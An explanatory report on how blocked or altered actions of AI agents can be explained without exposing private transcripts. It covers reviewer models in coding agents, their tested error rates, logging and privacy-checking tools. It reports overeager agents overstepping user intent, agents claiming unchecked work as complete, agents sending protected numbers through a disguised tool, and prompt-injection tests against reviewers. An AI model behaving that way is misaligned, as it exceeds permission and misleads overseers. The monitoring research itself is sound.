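# Explaining why an AI agent was blocked or overruled without disclosing the conversation

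## What an explanation of an agent's decision must do, and what a transcript gives away

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software, for example by sending an email, editing a file or running a command. It uses the same kind of model as a chatbot that answers questions, but runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads the result and proposes another action, until the task ends or something interrupts it.

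Companies and users often require an AI agent's proposed actions to pass a check, which may be a list of permissions, a second model or a person. When the check refuses or changes an action, somebody usually wants to know why. The fullest answer is the record of everything the agent read, wrote and did, but that record contains a lot of private information, some of it about people who have no part in the dispute.

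Companies, courts and researchers have faced this problem in at least eight forms: models that review a coding agent's actions, software that alters actions instead of stopping them, European rules on automated decisions, the investigation of an attack on the company Hugging Face, systems that summarise conversations for analysts, a court order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, explanations drawn from a model's internal activity, and cryptographic ways to check a decision without reading its inputs.

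### What one session records

A tool call is an action the agent asks software to carry out, such as "search the inbox for this name". The transcript is the full record of a session: the user's messages, the model's replies, the tool calls and their results. It may also include the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

The user writes very little of this. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had opted into public logging of their work with coding agents. The collection holds about 229,000 messages from users and 2 million tool calls, or nearly nine actions for every message that a person typed. An ordinary session can contain:

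- The user's own words, including any background the user gave to explain the request.
- Whatever the agent opened. If it searches an inbox for one letter, the text of every message it reads on the way enters the transcript as a tool result, and the agent carries those results forward into later turns. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, give the example of a file path that runs through a company's legal folder and ends in "layoff_bob.pdf". The path alone points to a person, an employer and a dismissal, even if nobody opens the file.
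- Other people's data. Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, made the point about inboxes in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*: the agent also reads what friends and family sent, and they may never have agreed to that.
- Passwords and access keys. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, searched 45 sessions from one developer's workstation and found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of them. Only 44 of the 1,326 affected records were prompts typed by the developer. The rest were the agent's own messages and the arguments of its tool calls, because the agent repeated secrets it had come across. One developer's habits are a thin basis for a general rate, but the route by which the secrets spread is not peculiar to him.
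- The model's reasoning, which can include guesses about the user's motives or health that nobody in the session ever stated.

A transcript can hold all of this and still lack the reason for a refusal. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies of agent records and treated permission information (what the agent was allowed to do, and within what limits) as a separate kind of content, which a log may omit even when it keeps every prompt and reply. They warn that a detailed log is not necessarily sufficient evidence. A log can also list actions that never happened. Khan and K S found that 40 of 3,548 requests to edit a file never succeeded. A log that recorded each edit when it was requested would list all 40 as done, and it would likewise show a blocked email as sent.

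### Who asks why

*Explanation* has a fairly exact meaning in research on explainable AI. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) takes its account from Miller's 2019 survey of what people look for in an explanation. An explanation assigns causal responsibility for an event. It is also an exchange, so its success depends on what the listener understands. And it is contrastive, because people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of what they expected. People with different expectations therefore need different facts about the same event.

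A user who expected an action to go through needs to know what stopped it, whether anything left her account and what she can change. Often one fact is enough. In the Los Angeles Times story, an agent gave the home address of Matt Robb, a Toronto man, to a buyer he had never met. Robb had expected the agent to ask him first, but he had granted it an "always allow" permission when he set it up. Explaining this to him did not require publishing his messages.

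The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent or supplies it to its staff, wants to know whether the check works. That takes counts across many sessions of how often the check stops harmless actions and how often it lets harmful ones through. The operator seldom needs one person's letters for this. If the operator is also the user's employer, those letters may be what the user most wants to keep from it.

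A third party affected by the action, such as the intended recipient of a message or a person whose details were in it, needs to know what happened to them or their data and where to complain. They have little legitimate interest in the user's reasons.

Regulators and courts ask whether the decision followed the stated rule and whether the operator applies it equally to everyone. They need evidence as well as the operator's explanation, since the operator may have an interest in the answer. An outside investigator has to reconstruct the sequence of events and may have to establish whether text planted in a document steered the agent, which can depend on the exact wording of a tool result. The public mostly wants to know how common such events are and what the operator has done about them, and the operator can answer that with totals.

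### Four questions to ask of any explanation

1. Is it specific? A specific explanation identifies this action, the rule that applied to it and the fact that triggered the rule. If the same words would fit a thousand other refusals, it is not specific.
2. Is it faithful? A faithful explanation names what in fact caused the decision. A language model can write a fluent and sensible reason for almost any outcome, so a plausible account is weak evidence of a faithful one.
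3. Can someone else check it? This requires something beyond the word of whoever made the decision.
4. What does it disclose, and to whom?

An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose an operator tells a user that the address she wrote to is on its list of fraudulent addresses. That is specific and may well be true, but she cannot check it because she cannot see the list. Khan and K S likewise treat each report an agent makes about its own work as a claim that needs separate proof. In their sessions, agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files, and for 57.8% of them there was no test, trial run or other check between the edit and the claim. Much of that work may have been fine, but a supervisor could not tell from the record.

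### An invented example: the blocked medical email

In an invented example, a patient named Anna uses an AI assistant to handle her medical correspondence. She types, "Please get my biopsy report to Dr Hale before Thursday's operation. I don't want my surgeon to know I'm asking someone else." The assistant searches her inbox, finds Dr Hale's address in a message from her sister, who was once his patient, and drafts an email with the report attached. Permission software blocks the email because Anna's settings let the assistant send medical files to her own hospital, but she must approve each message that sends them anywhere else.

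The five possible explanations below are ordered by how much they disclose. They also differ in what they let the reader do next. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) sorts explanatory information in roughly this second way, by whether it lets a person correct data, ask for more, request support or consult someone else.

If the explanation is just **"Blocked"**, Anna can only ask for a second look. She cannot tell whether the attachment, the address or a software fault caused the block, so she has nothing to argue against. Dr Hale would learn even from this that somebody had tried to write to him.

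**"Blocked: external data transfer"** is a reason code, a fixed category given in place of a written reason. Anna can now dispute the category, for instance if Dr Hale holds clinics at her own hospital and the address is internal, but she cannot dispute the rule because nobody has told her what it is. Codes can also disclose private information. Xia and Park observe that a placeholder reading "API key" reveals what sort of secret it replaced. Similarly, a code reading "medical data" would tell an employer that an employee's blocked message concerned somebody's health.

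"The assistant tried to email one medical file to an address outside the approved list. Medical files may go to other addresses only if the user approves the message. No approval is on record." Anna can challenge every part of this notice by replying that the file is not medical, that the address is approved, that she did approve the message or that the rule is a bad one. She can also approve it now. The notice includes no name, illness or doctor.

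Quoting Anna's message in the same notice shows a disagreement that "no approval is on record" had hidden. Anna asked for a specific file to be sent to a named recipient. A reasonable person could call that approval, and only her words can settle the question. But they also reveal a biopsy, an operation, its date and the fact that she is keeping something from her surgeon. The last detail is the most damaging and has no bearing on the block. Quoting only "get my biopsy report to Dr Hale" would serve the argument just as well.

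A reader given the whole transcript can question whether the agent found the right Dr Hale, whether the sister's message was genuine, and whether other text in the inbox had influenced the agent. But the transcript also discloses the sister's medical history, every other message the search opened, and the agent's speculation about why Anna wanted a second opinion. If the log left out the permission settings, the transcript would still lack the reason for the block, which the three-sentence notice included.

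In this example, the rule, the action and the missing permission give Anna most of what is useful to her, and disclosing more would reveal most of the private detail. The short notice's weakness is that the operator wrote it, so a reader who doubts it needs further evidence. Which evidence depends on the doubt. Anna can see her own message without any loss of privacy, since she wrote it. An investigator who suspects that a fraudster planted Dr Hale's address needs the sister's email and little else.

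### Why removing names is not enough

De-identification, the removal of names, addresses and other details that point directly to a person, does not protect that person when the transcript goes to a reader who already knows whose record it is. Anna's surgeon would recognise her in a nameless account of a patient with a biopsy and an operation on Thursday, and would learn from it the one thing she wanted to hide.

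Strangers can often work out who the person is too. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct identifiers, such as a name, from indirect ones. Its example of an indirect identifier, that a patient lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift, would get past any list of forbidden words.

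Ordinary details can also single a person out when combined. Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, simulated this with 133,262 artificial patient records. They revealed facts about a patient one at a time (age by decade, sex, ethnicity, main diagnosis and so on), none of them a direct identifier, and after each fact counted how many records still matched. Knowing the decade of age cut the typical group from 133,262 to about 13,700, and by the seventh or eighth fact it was in single figures. In the end, 79.9% of the 5,000 patients they sampled fell into a group smaller than five, and 64.6% were the only match. Identifying a patient would still require a second set of records with names in it.

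For many people the open web is that second set of records, and language models have made it cheap to search. Anthropic, an AI company, published 1,250 interviews with professionals after redacting some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and linked six of them to particular publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost under $0.50. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to public release and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) matched pseudonymous accounts to people in a similar way, and they argue that the tedium of tracing someone no longer protects anyone.

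*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested redaction on 822 artificial interviews based on real people with a public presence online, so the correct identity was known for each one. Wen and Li masked names and similar terms with a standard tool, then had 12 model configurations try to identify the speakers. In a test sample of 143 masked interviews, at least one configuration still identified the speaker in 85.3%. The masking had changed only 0.42% of the characters and left in place the ordinary phrasing that identified people, such as a role mentioned alongside a project and a span of years. The sample contained only interviews whose speakers some configuration had already identified without masking, so the figure shows how little masking helped but does not measure the average person's exposure. Wen and Li also searched all 1,250 real interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%), which they had no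 means of confirming.

Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting the average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%. But this method is poorly suited to explanations, because the reader would be contesting a decision using invented facts.

Ford and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the risk from de-identified clinical text is very low if it stays in a secure environment where accredited researchers work under supervision. Their conclusion is compatible with the other results because it depends on who can read the text and what else they can do while reading it. A transcript sent to a complainant or a newspaper would not have these protections.

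## Reviewer models that stop coding agents and return a reason

A programmer who works with a coding agent normally has the transcript on her own computer, so explaining a refusal to her discloses nothing she could not already read. However, she may not know the reason for the refusal. Two widely used products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, now provide one automatically. Each can use a reviewer model, separate from the agent, to approve or deny risky actions before they run. Privacy becomes a problem again once the programmer's employer collects the records.

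Both companies built reviewers because people had stopped reading the approval requests. Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file, and users accepted 93% of those requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had avoided requests by approving in advance every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

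Anthropic launched its reviewer, auto mode, in March 2026 and made it the default on several subscription plans in August. In current versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, so people who do not program will also see these refusals. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

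In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal log of agent misbehaviour, a user typed "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a shared computing cluster. The agent queried the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user might have meant a different job, and the one the agent chose might have belonged to a colleague.

Auto mode puts that deletion through three tiers of checks. The first allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, and any action the user has already allowed by a specific rule. The second allows edits to files inside the project folder, since the user can review them later through version control. Deleting a job fits neither description, so it goes to the third tier, the only one that uses a reviewer model. This tier also handles other shell commands, web requests and changes outside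 the project.

The model is first told to lean towards blocking and to give a one-word answer, yes to block or no to allow. It answers without reasoning, so the check is fast and uses little compute. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. It should block the cluster job, because the user never named that job.

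This design limits which actions can have an explanation, because the model reasons only about actions that its quick answer flagged. When it quickly approves an action, it leaves only a "no", meaning not flagged, and actions that the first two tiers let through never reach it. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the current manual, describes a sequence of steps in which the agent receives a reason only when the reviewer blocks an action. A user who asks why a deletion went ahead therefore has much less to go on than one who asks why a deletion was blocked.

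The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose because a claim that the user had already approved the action could sway the reviewer, and it strips out tool results because they could contain text planted by an outsider. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. With tool calls alone, the reviewer missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

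The drawback is that the reviewer cannot trace where a value came from. If the agent asks to delete "job abc123" and the user never typed that name, the agent may have found it in the cluster's list or made it up, and the reviewer cannot tell which. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect against planted text. It also limits what any explanation can contain. The reviewer could correctly report that the user had not named the job, but not the fact the user may most need, that the job belonged to a colleague, even if the cluster's list showed the owner's name.

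The same restriction also helps protect privacy. In the invented example of Anna's blocked email, a reviewer with this input would not have received her sister's message, so it could not have repeated the sister's medical history in its reason. The protection is incomplete because the reviewer still receives the agent's tool calls, and agents copy what they have read into later calls, as Khan and K S found with passwords.

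The current manual lists more inputs to the reviewer than the March article did. The reviewer also receives the project's file of standing instructions and any notes an organisation attaches for it to a tool's results. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer. Anthropic gives this description for reviews that Claude Code requests itself. It may not hold for the many sessions in which Anthropic's servers now run the review as part of the session's ordinary requests.

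### What the agent and the user receive after a denial

The agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. The March article stated that the denial included the reason, and the manual specifies that in most sessions the reason is only the name of the rule that the reviewer matched, such as "Data Exfiltration".

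That is a reason code, much like the "external data transfer" notice in Anna's case, but the Claude Code user can do more with it than Anna could. The user's notice gives the type of tool, the rule's name and a pointer to the permissions menu, where a list of recent denials shows the blocked command and lets her mark it for a retry. She can also print the rule's full wording because, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, the rules are ordinary sentences that come with the program. She still can't see from either lookup why the command matched the rule. A rule against sending sensitive data to outsiders, for example, might have matched because of the file, the destination or both.

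The user also can't tell from the rule's name whether her approval would help. Most of the built-in rules allow an action if she asks for it explicitly and precisely. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a project) doesn't lift the block, because she also has to name the branch. Her approval normally covers only that one action. The rule on data exfiltration has no such exception, so to send the data anyway, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

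A reviewer sometimes blocks an action because of something the user wrote hours earlier. If she tells the agent not to deploy anything until she has checked the code, the reviewer enforces that instruction, which it finds by rereading the conversation at each check. Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the message and end the restriction although nobody lifted it. A user who wants to be certain that the restriction will last has to write it as a fixed rule.

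Claude Code also blocks an action, to be safe, when the reviewer's answer is unreadable or the server times out. In these cases it shows a different message, stating that the check had no usable answer. This keeps the explanations faithful, because presenting every block as a broken rule would sometimes give a false cause and send users looking for a mistake they had not made.

After a single denial, the agent usually tries something else without asking the user, who finds out only if she looks. In the published design, three denials in a row or 20 in total stopped the agent and asked the user what to do, or ended the run if nobody was there to ask. The thresholds are the same today, but in an interactive session Claude Code now goes back to asking for approval and resumes auto mode once the user approves the pending action. An unattended run now continues without the blocked action, so its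 owner may not learn of 20 denials until she reads the results.

### Written rationales in Codex

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands without approval but cannot reach the network. It has to ask before acting outside the sandbox, and under Auto-review a second Codex agent answers instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues separate the two roles because the main agent, which OpenAI optimises to finish tasks, tends to treat an approval step as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

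According to OpenAI's manual, *Auto-review*, its reviewer receives more input than Anthropic's. It sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it seldom does. A reviewer with this input could trace a job number to the list it came from and name the job's owner. It could also repeat a line from a private file that the agent had opened, which does no harm if only the user sees the reason but would if it were shown to others.

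The reviewer returns a written rationale with its decision. After a denial, Codex passes the rationale to the main agent and tells it to either continue by a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. Timeouts have a separate label and a note that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can open a list of up to ten recent denials and approve one for a single retry. The reviewer also checks the retry. It takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if the policy does not let users overrule that kind of denial. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August 2026, so some of these details may have changed.

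Approvals are better documented in Codex than in auto mode. According to OpenAI, the reviewer returns a rationale whether it approves or blocks an action. In *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, a post on a blog about Codex, Vaughan (2026) describes a field that records the reason for either decision and recommends it to auditors and incident investigators. By default, Codex also keeps a transcript of its reviews on the user's computer, where the user can look for the reason an action was approved.

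Most actions never reach a reviewer, so neither product has a review of them to look up. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

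A reviewer's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it allows. Anthropic measured both on three sets of actions before launch. The first set contained 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The second contained 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused at the time or somebody had flagged afterwards. For the third, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send out sensitive data.

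| Test set | Error | Quick answer alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated data leaks | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage allows most of the harmless actions that the quick answer would have blocked, but it also allows some harmful ones. The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, a sample small enough that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

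In similar tests by OpenAI, the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved in March 2026. OpenAI says users often approve commands without understanding them, so the reviewer may have been right about some of the remaining 0.9%. Real traffic contained too few dangerous actions to test on, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of those that followed instructions planted by an attacker. The second figure drops to 90.2% when attacks involving destructive deletions and tampering are included, although the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the cases it let through were not serious enough to deny.

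Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic also compared it with human reviewers. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment and might have been more careful with their employer's database. Even so, the gap is wide, and people would probably also lose attention after dozens of identical requests outside the study.

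Most of these are companies' tests of their own products. Outside firms have also tested auto mode, though with Anthropic's involvement. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied artificial attacks. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, and the reviewer's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review on planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded under auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded under a version of Auto-review that OpenAI has since replaced.

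None of these rates gives the share of denials that are mistaken, which also depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions a reviewer with Anthropic's published rates would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so about five in six denials would be mistakes. In *Running auto mode in production*, published on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) reports that roughly 10% of recent session transcripts at the technology company Gusto included a denial, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is doing real work. That may be right, but at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a one-in-ten chance of a mistaken denial.

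If mistaken denials are that common, the action will often have been fine, and the person reading the reason needs one she can dispute.

### Whether the reasons are right

All of these tests scored only the decision to block or allow, so a reviewer that blocked a dangerous command but named the wrong rule would have scored the same as one that named the right rule.

The evidence on the reasons themselves is indirect. Trębacz and colleagues report that after a denial Codex finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases, and they partly credit the rationale. But the agent also receives the refusal itself and a firm instruction to find a safer route, and it might do as well with those alone. Running the agent with and without the rationale would test this. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that when the reviewer stopped him "it made sense and explained why". This is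 one customer's account on the vendor's own site, and a reason can make sense to a user and still be wrong.

Anthropic studied actions that its reviewer had wrongly allowed. In most of the cases it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger, for example that a command would overwrite shared history, but had misjudged whether the user had consented. It treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for the overwrite. Wrongful denials may have other causes. But if the reviewer also misreads consent when it blocks actions, the rule name that users now receive covers the danger, which the reviewer tends to recognise correctly, and leaves out its judgement about consent, which users would most want to dispute.

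An evaluator could test the reasons without examining the model's internals. For example, if the reviewer blocked a command for sending confidential data to an outside address, the evaluator could replace the address with a trusted one and submit the command again. If the reviewer still blocks it and gives the same reason, the address did not decide the outcome. The evaluator could also measure whether the reasons are useful by showing users a mixture of correct and mistaken denials, giving only half of the users the reasons, and counting how often each group overrides the correct denials. Whether a stated reason matches the model's internal computation is a separate and harder question.

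### What the employer receives

A rule name tells the user why the check stopped the agent. But her employer's security team often wants to know why the agent was attempting the action in the first place. To answer that, the team needs to know what she had asked for, which is in her messages.

OpenAI (2026) argues for collecting agent logs in an account of how it runs Codex for its own staff. Ordinary security logs record that a program started or a file changed, but defenders have to guess at the intent. Codex can export its own log of user prompts, approval decisions, tool call results and the network connections it allowed or refused. When monitoring software at OpenAI raises an alert about something Codex did, a triage model reads the original request and the agent's activity from that log. It passes its analysis to the security team, who separate normal behaviour and honest mistakes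 from real incidents. A model therefore reads the employee's words before any colleague does, although people review what it reports, as they do with the models that read logs after an incident.

Employers who have deployed agents widely tend to consider a record of this kind necessary. Evan Magnussen manages platform engineering at Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 employees. He told Vorwerck that letting everyone build their own workflows without such a record would be "very dangerous".

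A few settings determine how much of the conversation the log contains. Codex exports nothing until somebody turns the export on, according to the Codex documentation page *OpenTelemetry events* by vishnu-oai. Once export is on, Codex records only the length of each prompt unless the administrator asks for the text, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry*. He advises companies to leave the text out unless they have explicit agreements on handling the data, but OpenAI's published example configuration includes it. A log without prompts still contains tool results, which are recorded as separate entries, and Baumann and colleagues found far more tool calls than typed messages.

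OpenAI also uses fixed rules that involve no model and come with a written justification. One rule allows commands that view or list proposed code changes, with the justification that they only read. An administrator writes the justification once, before anybody runs the command, so it contains nothing about any employee. The software applies a rule by matching the opening words of a command, so it is clear which rule decided. Even an approval therefore has an explanation, but it gives only the rule's general purpose and does not cover anything unusual about a particular request. For refusals, Claude Code lets an organisation install its own check, which denies an action and returns a reason the organisation wrote, according to Anthropic's documentation.

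According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code's exported log by default records, for each decision, the tool's name, whether the action went ahead, and the user's email address where one is available. It omits the prompt and the command. An administrator can add those for the whole organisation. Turning on prompt text also turns on the text of the model's replies, unless the administrator disables that separately. Another setting exports entire requests and responses, which amounts to exporting the conversation.

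At the default settings, the employer learns from the log that a named employee's agent was refused, but almost nothing about why. The source field contains "config" whether the decision came from a personal rule, company policy or the permission mode, and Anthropic states that the entry does not show which. The entry also has no field for the name of the rule, which is the omission Wang and colleagues warned of.

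To fill the gap, an administrator can add the text of commands to the log or install a script that captures each blocked call. According to Anthropic, the script also captures denials that didn't come from the reviewer, so somebody would have to separate those out. Both methods collect the full command, including any file names and addresses in it. Logging the rule's name instead would disclose much less, but "Data Exfiltration" beside an employee's email address reads like an accusation. If harmless actions account for most denials, most of the people named would have done nothing wrong.

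## Actions that are changed instead of stopped

When a reviewer model blocks a coding agent's action, the programmer can at least find the denial in a list. Some software instead changes the action and lets it go ahead. It may leave out a piece of data the agent was about to send, or pass the user's request to a different model from the one she chose. She gets a completed booking or a fluent answer, and nothing in the result prompts her to question it, so somebody has to tell her about the change before she can ask why it was made.

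### Checking outgoing data against a written policy

Companies that supply agents publish privacy policies, but a user can't easily tell whether an agent follows them. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a program that checks this while the agent works. AudAgent runs on the user's computer, reads the traffic between the agent, its language model and its tools, and compares each item of personal data with rules. The rules can come from the company's policy or from the user, who writes them in ordinary sentences.

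To turn a policy into rules, AudAgent gives the text to four language models. Each model lists the kinds of data the company collects and, for each kind, how and why the company collects it, who else may receive it and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent keeps an entry only if at least three of the four models produced it. If each model judges an entry correctly 80% of the time and the models make their mistakes independently, an entry with three votes out of four is correct with probability 1/(1 + (0.2/0.8)²), or about 94%. The exponent is the number of votes for the entry minus the number against. Zheng and colleagues call independence an idealisation, since the models may share training data. They also checked the models only against each other, so if three models shared a reading that a lawyer would reject, it would still become a rule.

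While the agent runs, Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, searches each message for personal data such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. AudAgent records where each item came from, whether the task uses it, who is about to receive it and how long ago the agent obtained it. Policies usually refer to broad categories such as "contact information", so AudAgent also keeps a table that matches specific types of data, such as phone numbers, to those categories. It then moves each item through a sequence of states (collected, used, disclosed) and lets it advance only if the policy permits that step. An item that cannot advance, or that no rule covers, counts as a violation.

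AudAgent shows the user a diagram in a browser window of the agent, the model and the tools, with a line for each message between them. In one test, the researchers gave an agent partial details of a friend called Bob and asked it to complete his contact profile. Anthropic's policy, which applied because the agent used Claude, allowed the agent to collect and use the details. The researchers had added a rule against giving certain personal email addresses to outside tools, and when the agent put Bob's address into a web search, AudAgent marked the line for that message in red. In blocking mode, it would have stopped the message.

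The explanation consists of the type of data, the recipient and the rule that the message broke. The comparison that produces the verdict also produces this explanation, so it reflects the actual reason for the verdict, which a rationale written afterwards by a model may not.

Zheng and colleagues used US Social Security numbers to compare AudAgent with agents running without it. They asked four agents to search the web for the user's number, supposedly to check for a leak, and all four refused. When the researchers disguised the search tool as a file-saving tool, the agents built on Claude and Gemini sent the number without a warning, the one built on DeepSeek asked for confirmation first, and only the one built on GPT-4o still refused. None of the four companies' policies explicitly protected these numbers, so the researchers added a built-in rule against collecting or disclosing them,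 and AudAgent then blocked every attempt.

The detector is the weak part. It found 75% of the personal data in 100 prompts from a public test suite, and 86% of its detections were correct. On 100 harder samples, those figures fell to 52% and 64%. The researchers did not test other detectors on the same samples. The delay was half a second or less per task, after a start-up of about four seconds.

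### Deciding from the user's earlier answers

*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIEL, a system that starts from the user's past decisions rather than a written policy, which covers only what its writer thought to include. ARIEL checks whether an earlier answer logically settles a new request. For example, a user who let a bank have her full Social Security number to open an account would presumably let the same bank have part of it for the same purpose.

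ARIEL describes every request by five things: the data, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the purpose or conditions. Before the agent starts work, a language model puts the possible values in order, with data running from least to most sensitive and recipients from most to least trusted. It bases the order on the user's own decisions where they show one and on general social norms elsewhere. When a request arrives, ARIEL finds the past requests that differ from it in at most one respect, and the model places the old and new values in the order. A fixed rule then carries over a past approval if the new value comes no later in the order than the old one, and a past refusal if it comes no earlier. If several past decisions apply, ARIEL follows the majority. If there is a tie, or nothing applies, it asks the user.

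The test data came from two surveys in which people had judged whether disclosures were acceptable, one about smart-home assistants (500 people) and the other about student records (302 people). The system received 60 of each person's answers as history and had to predict ten others. The table shows GPT-5's results on student records. The F1 score, out of 100, combines the share of relevant cases a method finds with the share of its reported cases that are correct.

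| Method | F1 on disclosures the person accepted | F1 on disclosures the person rejected | Requests decided, of 3,020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the past answers and decides | 74.0 | 82.9 | 3,020 |
| Same, but may answer "undetermined" | 74.4 | 83.2 | 2,961 |
| ARIEL | 84.8 | 89.2 | 1,603 |
| Model reads the past answers, scored only on the requests ARIEL decided | 82.0 | 88.6 | 1,603 |

Asking GPT-5 to judge by general norms, without the person's history, did much worse, scoring 62.9 and 55.6. Flemings and colleagues emphasise that ARIEL cut the error on accepted disclosures by 40.6%, raising the score from 74.4 to 84.8. But ARIEL handed nearly half of the requests back to the user, and the plain method already scored 82.0 on those it kept. Most of the gain comes from recognising when to ask, as they acknowledge. That is useful, but a user who is asked about every second request may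 start approving them without reading, as users of coding agents did.

ARIEL's other advantage is that its explanation consists of a past decision and the step that links it to the new one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments from a person's history got worse when it wrote out its reasoning first. In 14 of the 20 errors the researchers read, it had treated different people or things as equivalent, for instance by assuming that someone who shared contacts with close friends would share them with housemates.

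### A phone number that never reached the restaurant

Flemings and colleagues introduce their problem with a restaurant booking. An invented version of it shows what each system could tell a user. Tom asks his agent to book a table for six, and the booking service requires a name, a time and a phone number. The agent prepares all three, but privacy software deletes the phone number and sends the rest. AudAgent itself would halt the whole message. ARIEL would only return a verdict on the number, so the agent's developer would have to add the deletion step.

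With AudAgent, Presidio recognises the phone number and the table classes it as contact information. The company's policy allows the agent to share contact information with services that carry out the task, so that check passes. But Tom once wrote a rule that booking sites must not have his phone number. He could receive this notice: "Phone number not sent to the booking service, because of your rule about booking sites." He would then know why the restaurant might turn him down, and he could lift the rule.

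With ARIEL, Tom has written no rule, but in May he refused to give this restaurant his email address for a booking. The new request differs only in the type of data. On a sensitivity ladder that Gemini 2.5 Pro generated for one survey participant, contact information is the fourth of six rungs. On a ladder like that, a phone number is as sensitive as an email address, so the refusal also applies to his phone number and the notice cites it.

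Tom may disagree. He might hate marketing emails and be glad of a call if the table isn't ready. The notice would then give the true cause of a wrong decision, and he could at least see the mistake and overrule it. The researchers examined 20 of ARIEL's errors. Ten came from a badly ordered ladder, five from a value on the wrong rung, and five from contradictions in the person's own answers. A past decision can also go out of date, and ARIEL can't detect this.

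When Presidio fails to recognise a number, AudAgent has nothing to check, so the number goes out and Tom receives no notice. Going by the two tests, Presidio would miss between a quarter and a half of the personal data an agent sends. AudAgent's check of purpose is also weak. It counts an item as relevant to the task if it appears again later, for example in a tool call, so a phone number that the agent sends for no good reason counts as relevant because the agent sent it.

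The decision that an explanation cites can itself be private. Tom can safely read about his own refusal on his own phone. If a speaker in a shared kitchen announced "location not sent, because in June you refused to share it with your partner", the explanation would be specific, faithful and easy to check, but it would also reveal what he wanted to keep to himself. The announcement could mention only that an earlier choice applied and leave the details for him to open alone. The restaurant needs even less information, and "withheld at the customer's request" would reveal his refusal to it, while it could learn very little from an empty field.

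Both systems also use language models to process the user's preferences. If those models run on a company's servers, the company receives any rule that names a clinic or an estranged relative. Flemings and colleagues got their largest improvements with Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on the user's own device. Running it there would avoid sending these rules to a company.

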